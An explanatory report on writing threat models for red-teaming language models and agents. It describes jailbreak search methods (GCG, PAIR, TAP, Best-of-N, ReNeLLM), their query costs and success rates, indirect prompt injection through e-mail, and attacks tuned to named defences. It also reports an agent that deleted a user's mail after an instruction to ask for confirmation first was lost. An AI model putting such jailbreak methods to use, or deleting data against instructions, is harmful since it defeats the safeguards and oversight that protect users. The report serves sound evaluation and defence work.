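# Threat models for red-teaming machine learning systems, with and without an attacker

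## What a threat model specifies, and what counts as non-adversarial

Red-teaming is a structured search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves harmfully. The system may be a model, such as a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text), or a product built around one. Some of these products are agents, which use tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages and moving files. Developers red-team systems before release and often afterwards. No search covers everything, so each one needs a threat model, a statement written in advance that specifies whose actions and which inputs the search covers and what results count as failures.

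Most published threat models describe an attacker, but a threat model can also cover failures that happen without one, such as when an AI system loses someone's mail or exposes their documents. The usual vocabulary fits these failures badly, in large part because people use "adversarial" to describe a hostile person, an input that makes a model fail, and the method of finding such an input. A case can be adversarial in one of these senses but not the others.

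### Where the term comes from

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, put the origin in American military simulations of the 1960s, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) links the colour to the Soviet Union. These accounts are compatible, because the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet side in the Cold War simulations it ran for the US government, regardless of who used the colour first. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology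 (NIST) definition for computer security, quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), still includes an adversary: "A group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack."

Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. AI developers adopted it quickly, and less than a year after the release the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise organised up to then. The term's meaning loosened as it spread. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration, and it does not mention an adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes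 and colleagues, 2025) holds instead that emulating adversaries is the defining feature of red-teaming. Testing for failures that involve no attacker therefore counts as red-teaming under the first definition but probably not under the second.

Sinha and colleagues compared the stages of work reported in 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when security teams normally settle scope and rules. Papers can leave out stages that teams went through, so the count may overstate how often AI teams skip this stage, but it suggests that many go straight to the attack.

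### The fields to fill in

According to Verma and colleagues, a threat model covers the risks a model is evaluated for and the actions and information available to an adversary. Dividing this into parts, and allowing for people who are not adversaries, gives eight fields.

The system under test may be the bare model or the whole product with its filters, tools and data sources. The actor is the person whose behaviour the tester imitates, and the goal is what that person wants. Access is what the actor can reach. An actor with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Gradients show how a small change of input would move the output. Knowledge includes whether the actor has seen the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Budget is the queries,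 time and money available to them. The point of entry is where the input comes in, and the failure criterion is the observable result that counts as harm.

Existing schemes share most of these fields but assume an attacker. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A NIST presentation by Vassilev lists four goals, none of which describes a user who only wants a correct answer: disrupting access to the model, causing incorrect output, learning private information about the training data or the model, and bypassing restrictions on the model's use.

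*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) contains a compact, conventional threat model. The attacker has black-box access through a text interface, can write any prompt and try again after seeing the reply, and knows neither the system prompt nor the training data. The attacker's goal is to elicit harmful or policy-violating content. The defender may add filters or change the system prompt but may not change the weights. An attack succeeds if an automated judge labels the response harmful or partly harmful. This is a good threat model, short enough for a reader to argue with, but it barely specifies the query budget. The attacker may "iterate across multiple queries", which could mean five or fifty thousand, and the number greatly affects who the attacker could be.

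The failure criterion deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the headline number depends on it. That number is mostly the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack produced the behaviour it sought. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, write it as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here g is the attack method, which generates N test cases x_1 to x_N; f_T(x_i) is the target model's reply to one of them, cut off after T tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one); y is the behaviour the attacker wants; and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 if not. The success rate depends on the criterion c applies, so rates measured under different criteria are not comparable. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Against The Achilles' Heel* that some researchers count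 an attack as successful unless the reply contains a phrase of apology, while others ask a second language model to judge. T matters too, since Mazeika and colleagues found that changing it could shift the rate by up to 30% when the classifier merely looked for certain strings.

The formula also assumes deterministic output. HarmBench has each model always emit its most probable next token, so a given prompt either works or does not. Deployed products usually sample among the likely tokens, so the same prompt produces the harmful behaviour with some probability, called its elicitation probability. Sending each prompt once and seeing no harmful behaviour does not show that this probability is zero.

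A criterion can also be too narrow for the harm that people care about. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer for a user, and counts a harmful act only if the agent took coordinated steps towards it. If an agent understood the user but clicked Delete instead of Save, the paper excludes the case as a general mistake that better capabilities will probably fix. That criterion is reasonable for research into whether agents keep to what users intend, but someone writing a threat model for a product should hesitate to copy it, because the user loses the file even when the deletion was a simple mistake.

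### How Microsoft's red team records a case

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five headings under which the team records a case. System and Actor have the same meanings as above. The heading Tactics, Techniques and Procedures covers the broad stages of an attack, the methods used in each stage and the exact steps to reproduce the attack. The team matches these where it can to two public catalogues of attacks, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS. Weakness is whatever in the System let the attack work. Impact is the downstream consequence, such as stolen data or harmful content.

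The team plans from impact, although it comes last in the scheme. A tester who starts from a harm that could really occur and works back to the ways of reaching it is more likely to find something that matters than one who starts from attack techniques and finds whatever they turn up. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest asking what the system can do and where people use it. A small model that cannot read base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) does not need to be tested for harmful instructions in base64. A given language model carries much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. This approach especially suits failures without an attacker, because the tester has no catalogue of techniques for them and can start only from the harm.

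The team does not assume that the Actor is hostile. One recorded case has a distressed user talking to a chatbot; in another an average user asks an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex, and the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that when the same harmful content reaches an attacker who worked for it and a benign user who stumbled on it, the benign user's case is probably the worse one. (A benign user, here and below, wants no harmful result and is not trying to get round any safeguard.)

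The scheme fits these cases a little awkwardly. For the distressed user, the record lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic and role-play as the technique. These entries describe what the testers did, since a person in distress is not playing a role or evading anyone's defences. The mismatch hardly matters when testers simulate an attacker, because they do what the attacker would do. But a benign user's actions differ from the testers', so a threat model has to distinguish them.

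| Field | What to write down | Microsoft's heading |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model alone, or product with filters, tools and data | System |
| Actor | The person the tester imitates, hostile or benign | Actor |
| Goal | What that person wants | Actor (as intent) |
| Access | Weights, programming interface, or the product's own screen | A Technique |
| Knowledge | What the person knows about the system | None |
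| Budget | Queries, time, money | None |
| Point of entry | Where the input comes in | Procedure |
| Failure criterion | The result that counts as harm | Impact |

The table has no row for Weakness because testers usually learn it from the test. The two gaps under Microsoft's headings, knowledge and budget, matter more. A team can include both in the Procedure, but no heading prompts it to.

### Points of entry, and how large a change may be

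Verma and colleagues sort attacks by point of entry into five numbered boxes, from the least access to the most. Box 1, which anybody can reach, is the text a user types into an application. Box 2 is the programming interface and its settings, along with stored embeddings (numerical codes for pieces of text) and proxy models (similar models that an attacker can examine freely). Box 3 covers the web pages, search indices, databases and prompt examples that an application fetches for the model. Boxes 4 and 5 cover the weights, the training algorithm and the training data, where attacks are more likely to come from an insider or a state.

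This scheme classifies an attack by the highest level of access it needs, whether to prepare it or to carry it out. For example, someone may develop a prompt on an open proxy model and then send it to a closed commercial one. If the prompt also works there, this is called transfer, and the attack belongs in box 2 even though the final step only requires typing a prompt.

A defender can use the boxes to decide where to look first. A company that mainly fears a hostile journalist, for example, should start with box 1. Verma and colleagues designed the boxes with attackers in mind, but ordinary problems can enter at the same points: a typing error at box 1, a malformed document at box 3, and a routine round of further training at boxes 4 and 5. The ordering does not apply to these cases, because it ranks attacks by the access an attacker must gain, and benign users already have whatever access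 the product gives them.

The point of entry does not determine how far an input may depart from a normal one. Mazeika and colleagues contrast automated red-teaming of language models with older research on image classifiers, in which the attacker alters an existing input, such as a photograph, within a fixed bound so that its meaning stays the same but the model's label changes. An attacker in automated red-teaming starts from scratch and may use any input, with no meaning to preserve. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it, also has different effects in the two settings. It makes a classifier smoother, so that nearby inputs get the same label, whereas it restricts what a generative model will output.

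*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) puts the same contrast more formally. For a classifier f, an input x and its true label y, the requirement is

f(x + δ) = y for every small change δ

For a language model, with an indicator h that equals 1 when an output is harmful, it is

h(f(x)) = 0 for every prompt x

Unlike the classifier's requirement, which is defined relative to the unaltered input x, the language model's requirement has no reference case. A prompt matters only because it might trigger bad output.

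Covering ordinary use requires the set of inputs that people do send and some idea of how often they send them. Tiny alterations of a reference message don't represent this set, and "every prompt" includes strings that nobody will ever type. The size of a change also doesn't separate hostile inputs from harmless ones. An attacker's altered photograph stays within a tight bound, but so do the inputs tested by SecLens, a search method from *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025). SecLens searches for problems among close paraphrases of a harmless request, assuming a user who means no harm.

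### Three questions about a change

A perturbation is a change to a system's input, surroundings or weights, compared with a reference case. It is adversarial if someone chose it because it makes the system fail. It is non-adversarial if it arises in ordinary use or at random, and nobody chose it to cause failure.

Who wants the failure? This is the line that *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws between safety, which concerns unintentional failures, and security, which concerns intentional attacks. One has to ask it about everyone involved, not only the user. (In research on misaligned agents, as Sinha and colleagues remark, the software itself takes the adversary's place, and they see a parallel with the way security teams model insiders.)

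An attacker, a tester or a search program may have chosen the variation, or it may have come from a user typing in a hurry or from chance.

One question is whether anyone watched the model's responses and kept the input variants on which it failed. Benign users also respond to the model, as when they reword a question after a poor answer, but they are trying to avoid failure.

| Case | Who wants the failure | Who or what chose the variation | Did the choice depend on the model's responses? |
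|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised harmful request | The user | The user's search program | Yes |
| Harmful request altered at random | The user | Chance | No, provided every attempt counts |
| Ordinary request that a tester searched for | Nobody in the situation imitated | The tester's search program | Yes |
| Ordinary use | Nobody | The user's habits and circumstances | No |
| Injected text | A third party | That third party | Sometimes |

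The optimised harmful request is adversarial by every criterion. A program repeatedly rewords a forbidden request, guided by the model's outputs or gradients, until the model complies.

Random alterations are harder to classify. If a user wants forbidden content and a program scrambles the spelling of the request without looking at the replies, the user is hostile but the perturbation is non-adversarial, because nobody chose that spelling for its effect. A tester who draws 100 such spellings and reports the share that succeed has measured how the model handles random noise in a harmful request. If the user instead keeps drawing until one works, the final spelling depends on the model's responses, which makes the case closer to an optimised perturbation. If each independent draw has a 1% chance of success, 100 draws have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The probability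 that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour is called the aggregate risk, and it can be large even when the rate for a single query looks negligible.

The case readers most often misclassify is an ordinary request that was found by search. Chen and colleagues specify a benign, non-adversarial user in their threat model and look for cases where the prompt is benign, the model completes the task, and the reply is still harmful. Jones and colleagues do something similar with computer-use agents. They start from harmless instructions, exclude harmful requests and injected text by definition, and repeatedly reword the instructions based on what the agent did on the last run. In both studies the user is benign, but the perturbation is adversarial because the search kept the wordings that led to harm.

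The results of Chen and colleagues show how much this matters. With GPT-4o as the target and a language model as judge, a random baseline drew out harmful additions to an otherwise adequate answer in 18.1% of cases, and their search did so in 67.5%. The prompts in both conditions are supposed to look like ordinary requests. The larger figure is far from the rate at which real users meet the problem, and the smaller one is not that rate either, since it depends on the requests the researchers began with. A search of this kind shows that requests that trigger the problem exist and what they look like, which is valuable when the harm is severe. The prompts may also be less ordinary than intended, because SecLens discards candidates that its naturalness detector flags, and an optimiser working under a threshold tends to end up close to it.

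A system can fail in ordinary use without anyone searching for the failure. In February 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an agent had begun deleting mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. She had tried it for weeks on a test inbox before connecting it to her real one. In a post that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier context to save room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it attempted to delete emails. This disagreement does not affect the answers to the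 three questions. Nobody wanted the failure, and nobody had chosen the size of the inbox to produce it. The reference case was the test inbox, and the perturbation, if Yue is right, was the volume of mail.

Some failures involve no perturbation. Early in 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat drew on confidential e-mails that a customer's policy should have kept from it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) attributes the failure to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The error required no unusual wording or load, and it affected everyone who had mail in those folders. The three questions do not apply in such a case. A normal software test that checks each folder would have found the error, and a threat model for the whole product should require one.

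Injected text, also called indirect prompt injection, consists of instructions that a third party places in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is benign and makes an ordinary request, but the third party wrote the text to make the system fail. This is why a threat model should consider whether anyone wants the failure, not just whether the user does. Attackers with an account on the same product can test the text and revise it based on the model's responses, while those without one must guess what will work.

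### An e-mail assistant, with and without a scammer

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their headings with an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail, an example that suits both kinds of row. Suppose that when the user opens a thread and presses a button, the software appends the text of every message in the thread to a fixed instruction to summarise, then sends the result to a language model. The summary appears on screen and may contain links. The assistant cannot send, move or delete anything.

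In their example, a scammer sends a message with hidden text that instructs the assistant to drop its task and output a malicious link. This report adds the row for an ordinary user, who has a thread of sixty messages with nested replies, repeated signatures and legal notices, and a table that a mail program has flattened into a column of numbers.

| Actor and goal | Access and knowledge | Budget | Point of entry | Failure criterion |
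|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer, who wants the reader to click a link | Can send mail to the user; cannot see the prompt or the summary; may rehearse on an account of their own | As many messages as the spam filter lets through | Text of an incoming message (box 3) | The summary shows the scammer's link or follows an instruction from the message |
| Ordinary user, who wants a correct summary | Can press the button; knows nothing about the prompt | No attempts at failure; record how many such threads users summarise in a week | Text of the whole thread (box 3) | The summary omits or misstates a date, sum or decision on which the user would act |

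The budget column means different things in different rows. For the scammer, it limits effort. The ordinary user isn't trying to break anything, so the column should instead give exposure, the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. A team that leaves the cell blank because there is no attacker will lack the figure it needs to judge how much a rare error matters.

Both actors' text enters at the same place and may trigger the same weakness. Language models often struggle to tell instructions from data, which the scammer exploits. A colleague's honest "ignore the figures above and use these", quoted four replies deep, is also phrased as an instruction, and the model might apply it to the wrong part of the thread. No filter for malicious text would or should remove that sentence. The failure criteria also need different checks. A program can look for the scammer's link in the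 summary, but a person or another model has to read the thread to find the missing date.

The ordinary user's row leaves the tester to decide where the threads come from. The tester can draw them at random from real mailboxes, with permission, and count the errors, which can give an error rate. Or they can lengthen and garble threads step by step and keep the ones that make the summary go wrong, which can find a worst case. Both methods assume the same benign user, so readers can't tell from the results whether they show a rate or a worst case unless the threat model records how the tester chose the threads.

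## Testing with optimised prompts

In most automated red-teaming of language models, a program tries many wordings of a request that the model should refuse and keeps the ones that make a chosen harmful output more likely. This search is called prompt optimisation, and a wording that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The threat model is a hostile user at box 1 or box 2, and the harm is nearly always text that this user reads.

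Write x for the harmful request, s for the text the attacker is free to change, and y for the reply the attacker wants, a run of tokens y_1 to y_m. The search looks for the s that maximises

log P(y | x, s) = Σ log P(y_t | x, s, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where P is the probability the model assigns, and the sum runs over the m tokens because the model produces them one at a time. An attacker who could write out the whole of y would not need the model, so in practice y is only an opening, a few words in which the model agrees to help. The hope is that a model that has begun to comply will carry on.

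Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, find two faults with using a target opening as a stand-in for a harmful answer. Nearly all the standard targets begin with "Sure, here", so a model that would naturally use different words to agree is harder to push towards the target and looks safer than it is. A model can also produce the target and then refuse.

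Programs without access to the model's probabilities replace log P with a score for the reply, usually assigned by a second language model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes all these methods as one loop that proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the best and updates how it proposes new ones. The methods differ in how much of the model they need access to and how many times the loop has to run.

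### Gradient search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, needs white-box access. It adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to the request and improves it by swapping tokens. Because tokens are discrete, GCG cannot adjust them gradually along the gradient. At each step, it instead uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, runs the model on 512 of the resulting suffixes and keeps the best. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 500 backward passes (which compute gradients) for a single harmful request at the default 500 steps. The finished suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The tester then sends the request with this suffix once and has the reply judged.

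An attacker who lacks the target's weights can optimise prompts on an open proxy model and hope they also work on the target. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is now used mostly as a baseline. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient-based prompt optimisation unreliable and recommend searching in ordinary text.

### Search by another language model

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only black-box access. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model revises the prompt based on the refusal, for up to 60 replies per request in the set-up that Beyer and colleagues describe. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several lines of prompts at once and drops the weak ones. Either search can stop as soon as the judge scores a reply as harmful. The prompts read like normal prose, often a story or a professional pretext,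 so a filter for gibberish will miss them. Another variant takes more compute and trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that work.

### Repeated sampling

Best-of-N, an attack from Hughes and colleagues, involves almost no search. A program sends many copies of the same request, each randomly garbled but still legible, and the attack succeeds if any reply counts as harmful. Resending an unaltered prompt can also work.

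*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed this method 100 calls per request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) allowed about 10,000 on mid-sized open models, which was enough to succeed on most prompts. Success rates vary widely between requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which combined repeated sampling with other techniques, some requests succeeded on nearly every draw, others rarely, and many not once in 100 draws.

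| Method | Access | Queries for one harmful request | Text of the prompt | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box, to the target or a proxy | 256,000 forward passes, then one reply | Mostly unreadable | The judge counts the single final reply as harmful |
| PAIR, TAP | Black-box | Tens of replies | Ordinary prose | The judge counts any reply along the way |
| Best-of-N | Black-box | 100 to 10,000 replies | Garbled but legible | The judge counts any of the N replies |

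### Results on recent models

He and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests against five models: two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. With up to 100 calls per request, the average success rate was 60.8% for PAIR, 70.3% for TAP and 81.3% for Best-of-N. The best method, ReNeLLM, uses an attacking model to rewrite the request and set it inside another task. It averaged 98.7% and needed about four calls. CodeAttack, which uses eight fixed templates to present the request as a programming task, reached 90.7% without any search. Results varied widely between models, with TAP reaching 94.5% on one Llama model but 22.5% on one gpt-oss model. The team also combined components that need few calls into a single attack, which reached 85% within 20 calls on GPT-5, released in August 2025.

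Newer commercial models resist optimised prompts better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if four of five judge models from different companies agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, three levels deep | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
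| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (about half the categories) | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain some of the gap. He concludes that the best models are still "reliably breakable", a strong phrase given that the search failed on more than nine in ten requests. The phrase fits an attacker who will accept an answer to any harmful request, but it fits much less well if the attacker needs a particular answer.

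In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single templates that work on more than 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. They assembled 1,000 templates at random from 67 known tricks and had an experienced red-teamer compose 500 more. Against Grok 4.5, they found 63 universal jailbreaks among the random templates and 385 among the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and 231, respectively. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

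None of the 1,500 templates succeeded against Fable 5, while TAP succeeded on one request in twenty. These results are compatible because Timm and colleagues required one template to cover most of a domain and excluded every method that adapts to the target's replies, which would have cost too much to run across all their requests. Their universal criterion is better for assessing the threat from somebody planning a chemical weapons attack, who needs answers to a long series of related questions. The per-request figure is more useful to a company that would be embarrassed by a single reply.

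The number of attempts allowed in a test matters more as models become harder to break. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an evolutionary search succeeded on every request against a small Qwen model within ten attempts, while most of its gains against the gpt-oss models came between the tenth attempt and the fiftieth. A tester who stopped at ten would have ranked the models correctly but greatly overestimated how well the gpt-oss models resist attack.

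### Attacks adapted to a named defence

All the attacks so far are generic. Nasr and colleagues tuned an attack to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Many of the 12 are designed to stop injected text. Two that deal with hostile users are RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt to the model's input, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks. On HarmBench requests, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100%. A gradient search beat RPO 96% of the time.

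They deliberately set no tight limit on computing, because they were asking whether a defence works at all, and they do not count a defence as secure if a rented cluster can break it in a day. This partly explains why their figures are higher than the single-digit rates for Anthropic's models. The targets also differ, and a TAP search only three levels deep is close to the generic, small-budget attacks they criticise. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the success rate for an attacker who had studied Fable 5's safeguards.

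The same team ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

### What a success and a failure license

A successful search proves that a prompt exists which makes this model, in this configuration, produce a reply that this judge classifies as harmful. It also puts an upper bound on the effort needed to find one. One adapted attack that works reliably is enough to reject a developer's claim that a defence is robust. As with SecLens, the result does not measure how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use. Where the model samples its output, the tester should also resend the successful prompt, perhaps a hundred times, because a search that stops at its first success cannot distinguish a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% from one that works every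 time.

A failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A defensible conclusion is limited to the method and budget tested, for example that TAP found no successful prompt with this attacking model and this many calls.

Random sampling from a fixed pool supports a slightly stronger conclusion. None of Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random templates was universal against Fable 5, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of universal templates in the pool extends up to about 0.37%. Because the 67 tricks combine into more than 100 million templates, the pool could still contain several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks. The bound also covers only templates built from those tricks.

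### What the search leaves out

The method starts from a harmful request, so it will not find harm that follows from a harmless one. It also misses harms that its scorer doesn't recognise. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that most automated red-teaming optimises against content-safety judges, which recognise insults, sexual content and criminal advice but have seen few examples of malware or of data leaking through a web address. An attacking model trained on such a judge may end up producing only profanity if that is the easiest way to earn a reward. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem by requiring the search to cover several categories of harm and to keep its prompts varied.

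A search that calls only the model cannot find weaknesses outside it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which the team used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. The team then used injected text to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A judge might not find any single reply in that chain harmful.

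The product's owner may also be monitoring queries. He et al. chose calls to the target as their unit of budget partly because providers limit them, and because repeated hostile queries can get an account suspended. A tester whose account is exempt from those limits measures the model without one of its defences. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed et al. (2024) argue that research on attacks assumes far too much about what attackers know and can do. One of their cases is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a nurse or doctor, is assumed to have the detection model's weights, and even in the version with partial knowledge must know roughly 24,700 entries of a week's access log. Eykholt et al. estimate that a physician would see about 140. Their paper is about attacks that fool classifiers, but the same criticism applies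 to sending 10,000 near-identical prompts from one account, though not to developing a prompt on an open model and sending it once.

A reply can also count as a success without being useful. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable detail, but the people who checked the automated judge were not chemists or biologists, and they asked only whether an expert would have enough to assess, not whether the content was right. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers and most of them written by experienced red-teamers. It concluded that jailbroken models keep their capabilities, even though reading and writing in cipher gives a model extra work. Testers should therefore not count on garbled output as a safeguard.

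### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer", a saying they take from a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that might have been built to evade a machine-learning phishing detector, and found cropped, masked and stretched logos. Microsoft's testers likewise report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods in their own work, and sometimes better. Hand-written jailbreaks also circulate on forums much more widely than GCG suffixes. Since the weights of most commercial systems aren't available, the testers recommend prioritising simple techniques.

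This seems right as an argument about gradients, and CodeAttack's 90.7% from eight templates supports it, but the evidence is thinner than the saying suggests. Forums show only what people share, and a well-funded attacker has good reason not to share. The argument also doesn't extend to automated search in general. Franco's attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed, running on local hardware without a human expert, and anyone who can set that up can run TAP.

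The usual reply is that a tester can assume a stronger attacker than the one expected, as engineers design a structure to carry several times its expected load. Generalised adversarial testing goes beyond using gradients by letting the tester alter the model itself, either by training it a little further on harmful examples or by changing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Customers of a hosted model can do neither, so if the harmful behaviour still does not appear, they are unlikely to elicit it with prompts alone.

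The comparison with loads is flawed because a GCG search does not include the prompts that a person would write, whereas a thirty-tonne load on a beam includes a ten-tonne one. The HarmBench team trained a model called R2D2 against GCG. It resisted other attacks that aim at a fixed target string fairly well, but Beyer and colleagues note that it remained susceptible to PAIR. White-box access gives an attacker more power in principle, but a particular white-box attack can still be a weaker test than a black-box one. Withstanding GCG therefore does not show that a model would withstand a person with a good cover story.

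Altering the weights is closer to a real overload test, but models rarely pass. Researchers have repeatedly restored harmful behaviour with a small amount of further training. Such a failure shows that the capability is still in the model, but not that any prompt can reach it. The test is worth running where the harm would be very severe and a pass would change a decision. For most hosted products, fixed templates and an attacking model should come first. Once a developer releases the weights, every attacker has white-box access and can retrain the model, so the test no longer assumes more access than attackers really have.

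### How the measured rate goes wrong

Small datasets are the simplest problem. Most collections of harmful requests hold 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, assuming that future requests will resemble those in the collection. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack works nearly every time, but too few to distinguish a 45% success rate from a 55% one.

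Set-up details that papers often omit can matter as much. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model under several defensible configurations, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt. They also found that widely used implementations sometimes return attacks containing control tokens that no user could type.

The number of calls allowed can change which attack method ranks higher. Against the smaller Llama 3.1 model, He and colleagues found TAP ahead of Best-of-N after five calls, at 60.5% to 43.5%, but behind it after 100, at 91.5% to 96.0%. It also matters which calls are counted. ReNeLLM makes very few calls to the target but many to the attacking model. An attacker who fears a ban and one who is short of computing power would choose different methods, and a table with only one measure of resource use will mislead one of them.

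Automated judges make errors. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 replies and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The misses matter more for their purpose, and their jailbreak counts are probably too low. For Best-of-N, false alarms are the greater danger because they accumulate over many calls, just as aggregate risk does. If the errors were independent, a judge with a 2.3% false alarm rate would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless replies about 90% of the time. The errors are not independent, since a judge seldom mistakes a flat refusal for compliance, but a success rate that depends on one hit among many replies still needs checking by hand.

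The correction can be large. Franco's panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the first judge had flagged for PAIR against Opus 4.8, but 93.8% of those for TAP against Fable 5.1. The panelists also disagreed. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. The panel could remove false alarms but not recover misses, because it received only the replies that the first judge had flagged.

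Some of this disagreement isn't error at all, because the judges are answering different questions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then had eight automated evaluators score the same 1,040 replies to GCG prompts, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. A human annotator put success at 4.2% and 5.0%, which is hardly a difference. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool 3.5% and 7.7%, so a paper that used one of them could report that the newer model was safer and a paper that used the other could report the opposite. On another judge's five-point scale, moving the cutoff from 3 to 5 cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. (These rates are far below the 71% to 85% above, also for GCG. The models and settings differ,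 and Beyer and colleagues counted a success at any step of the search, where Wan and colleagues scored one reply per request.)

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model asked for fake news replies with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car. An evaluator that looks for refusals counts this as a success, but a person who asks whether the reply could deceive anyone does not. Whoever writes the threat model has to decide before the test begins whether compliance is enough to count as a failure or the reply must be capable of causing harm. The failure criterion should state that decision and name the judge, its version, its instructions and its cutoff. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence, which takes perhaps a day.

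## Testing with adversarial images

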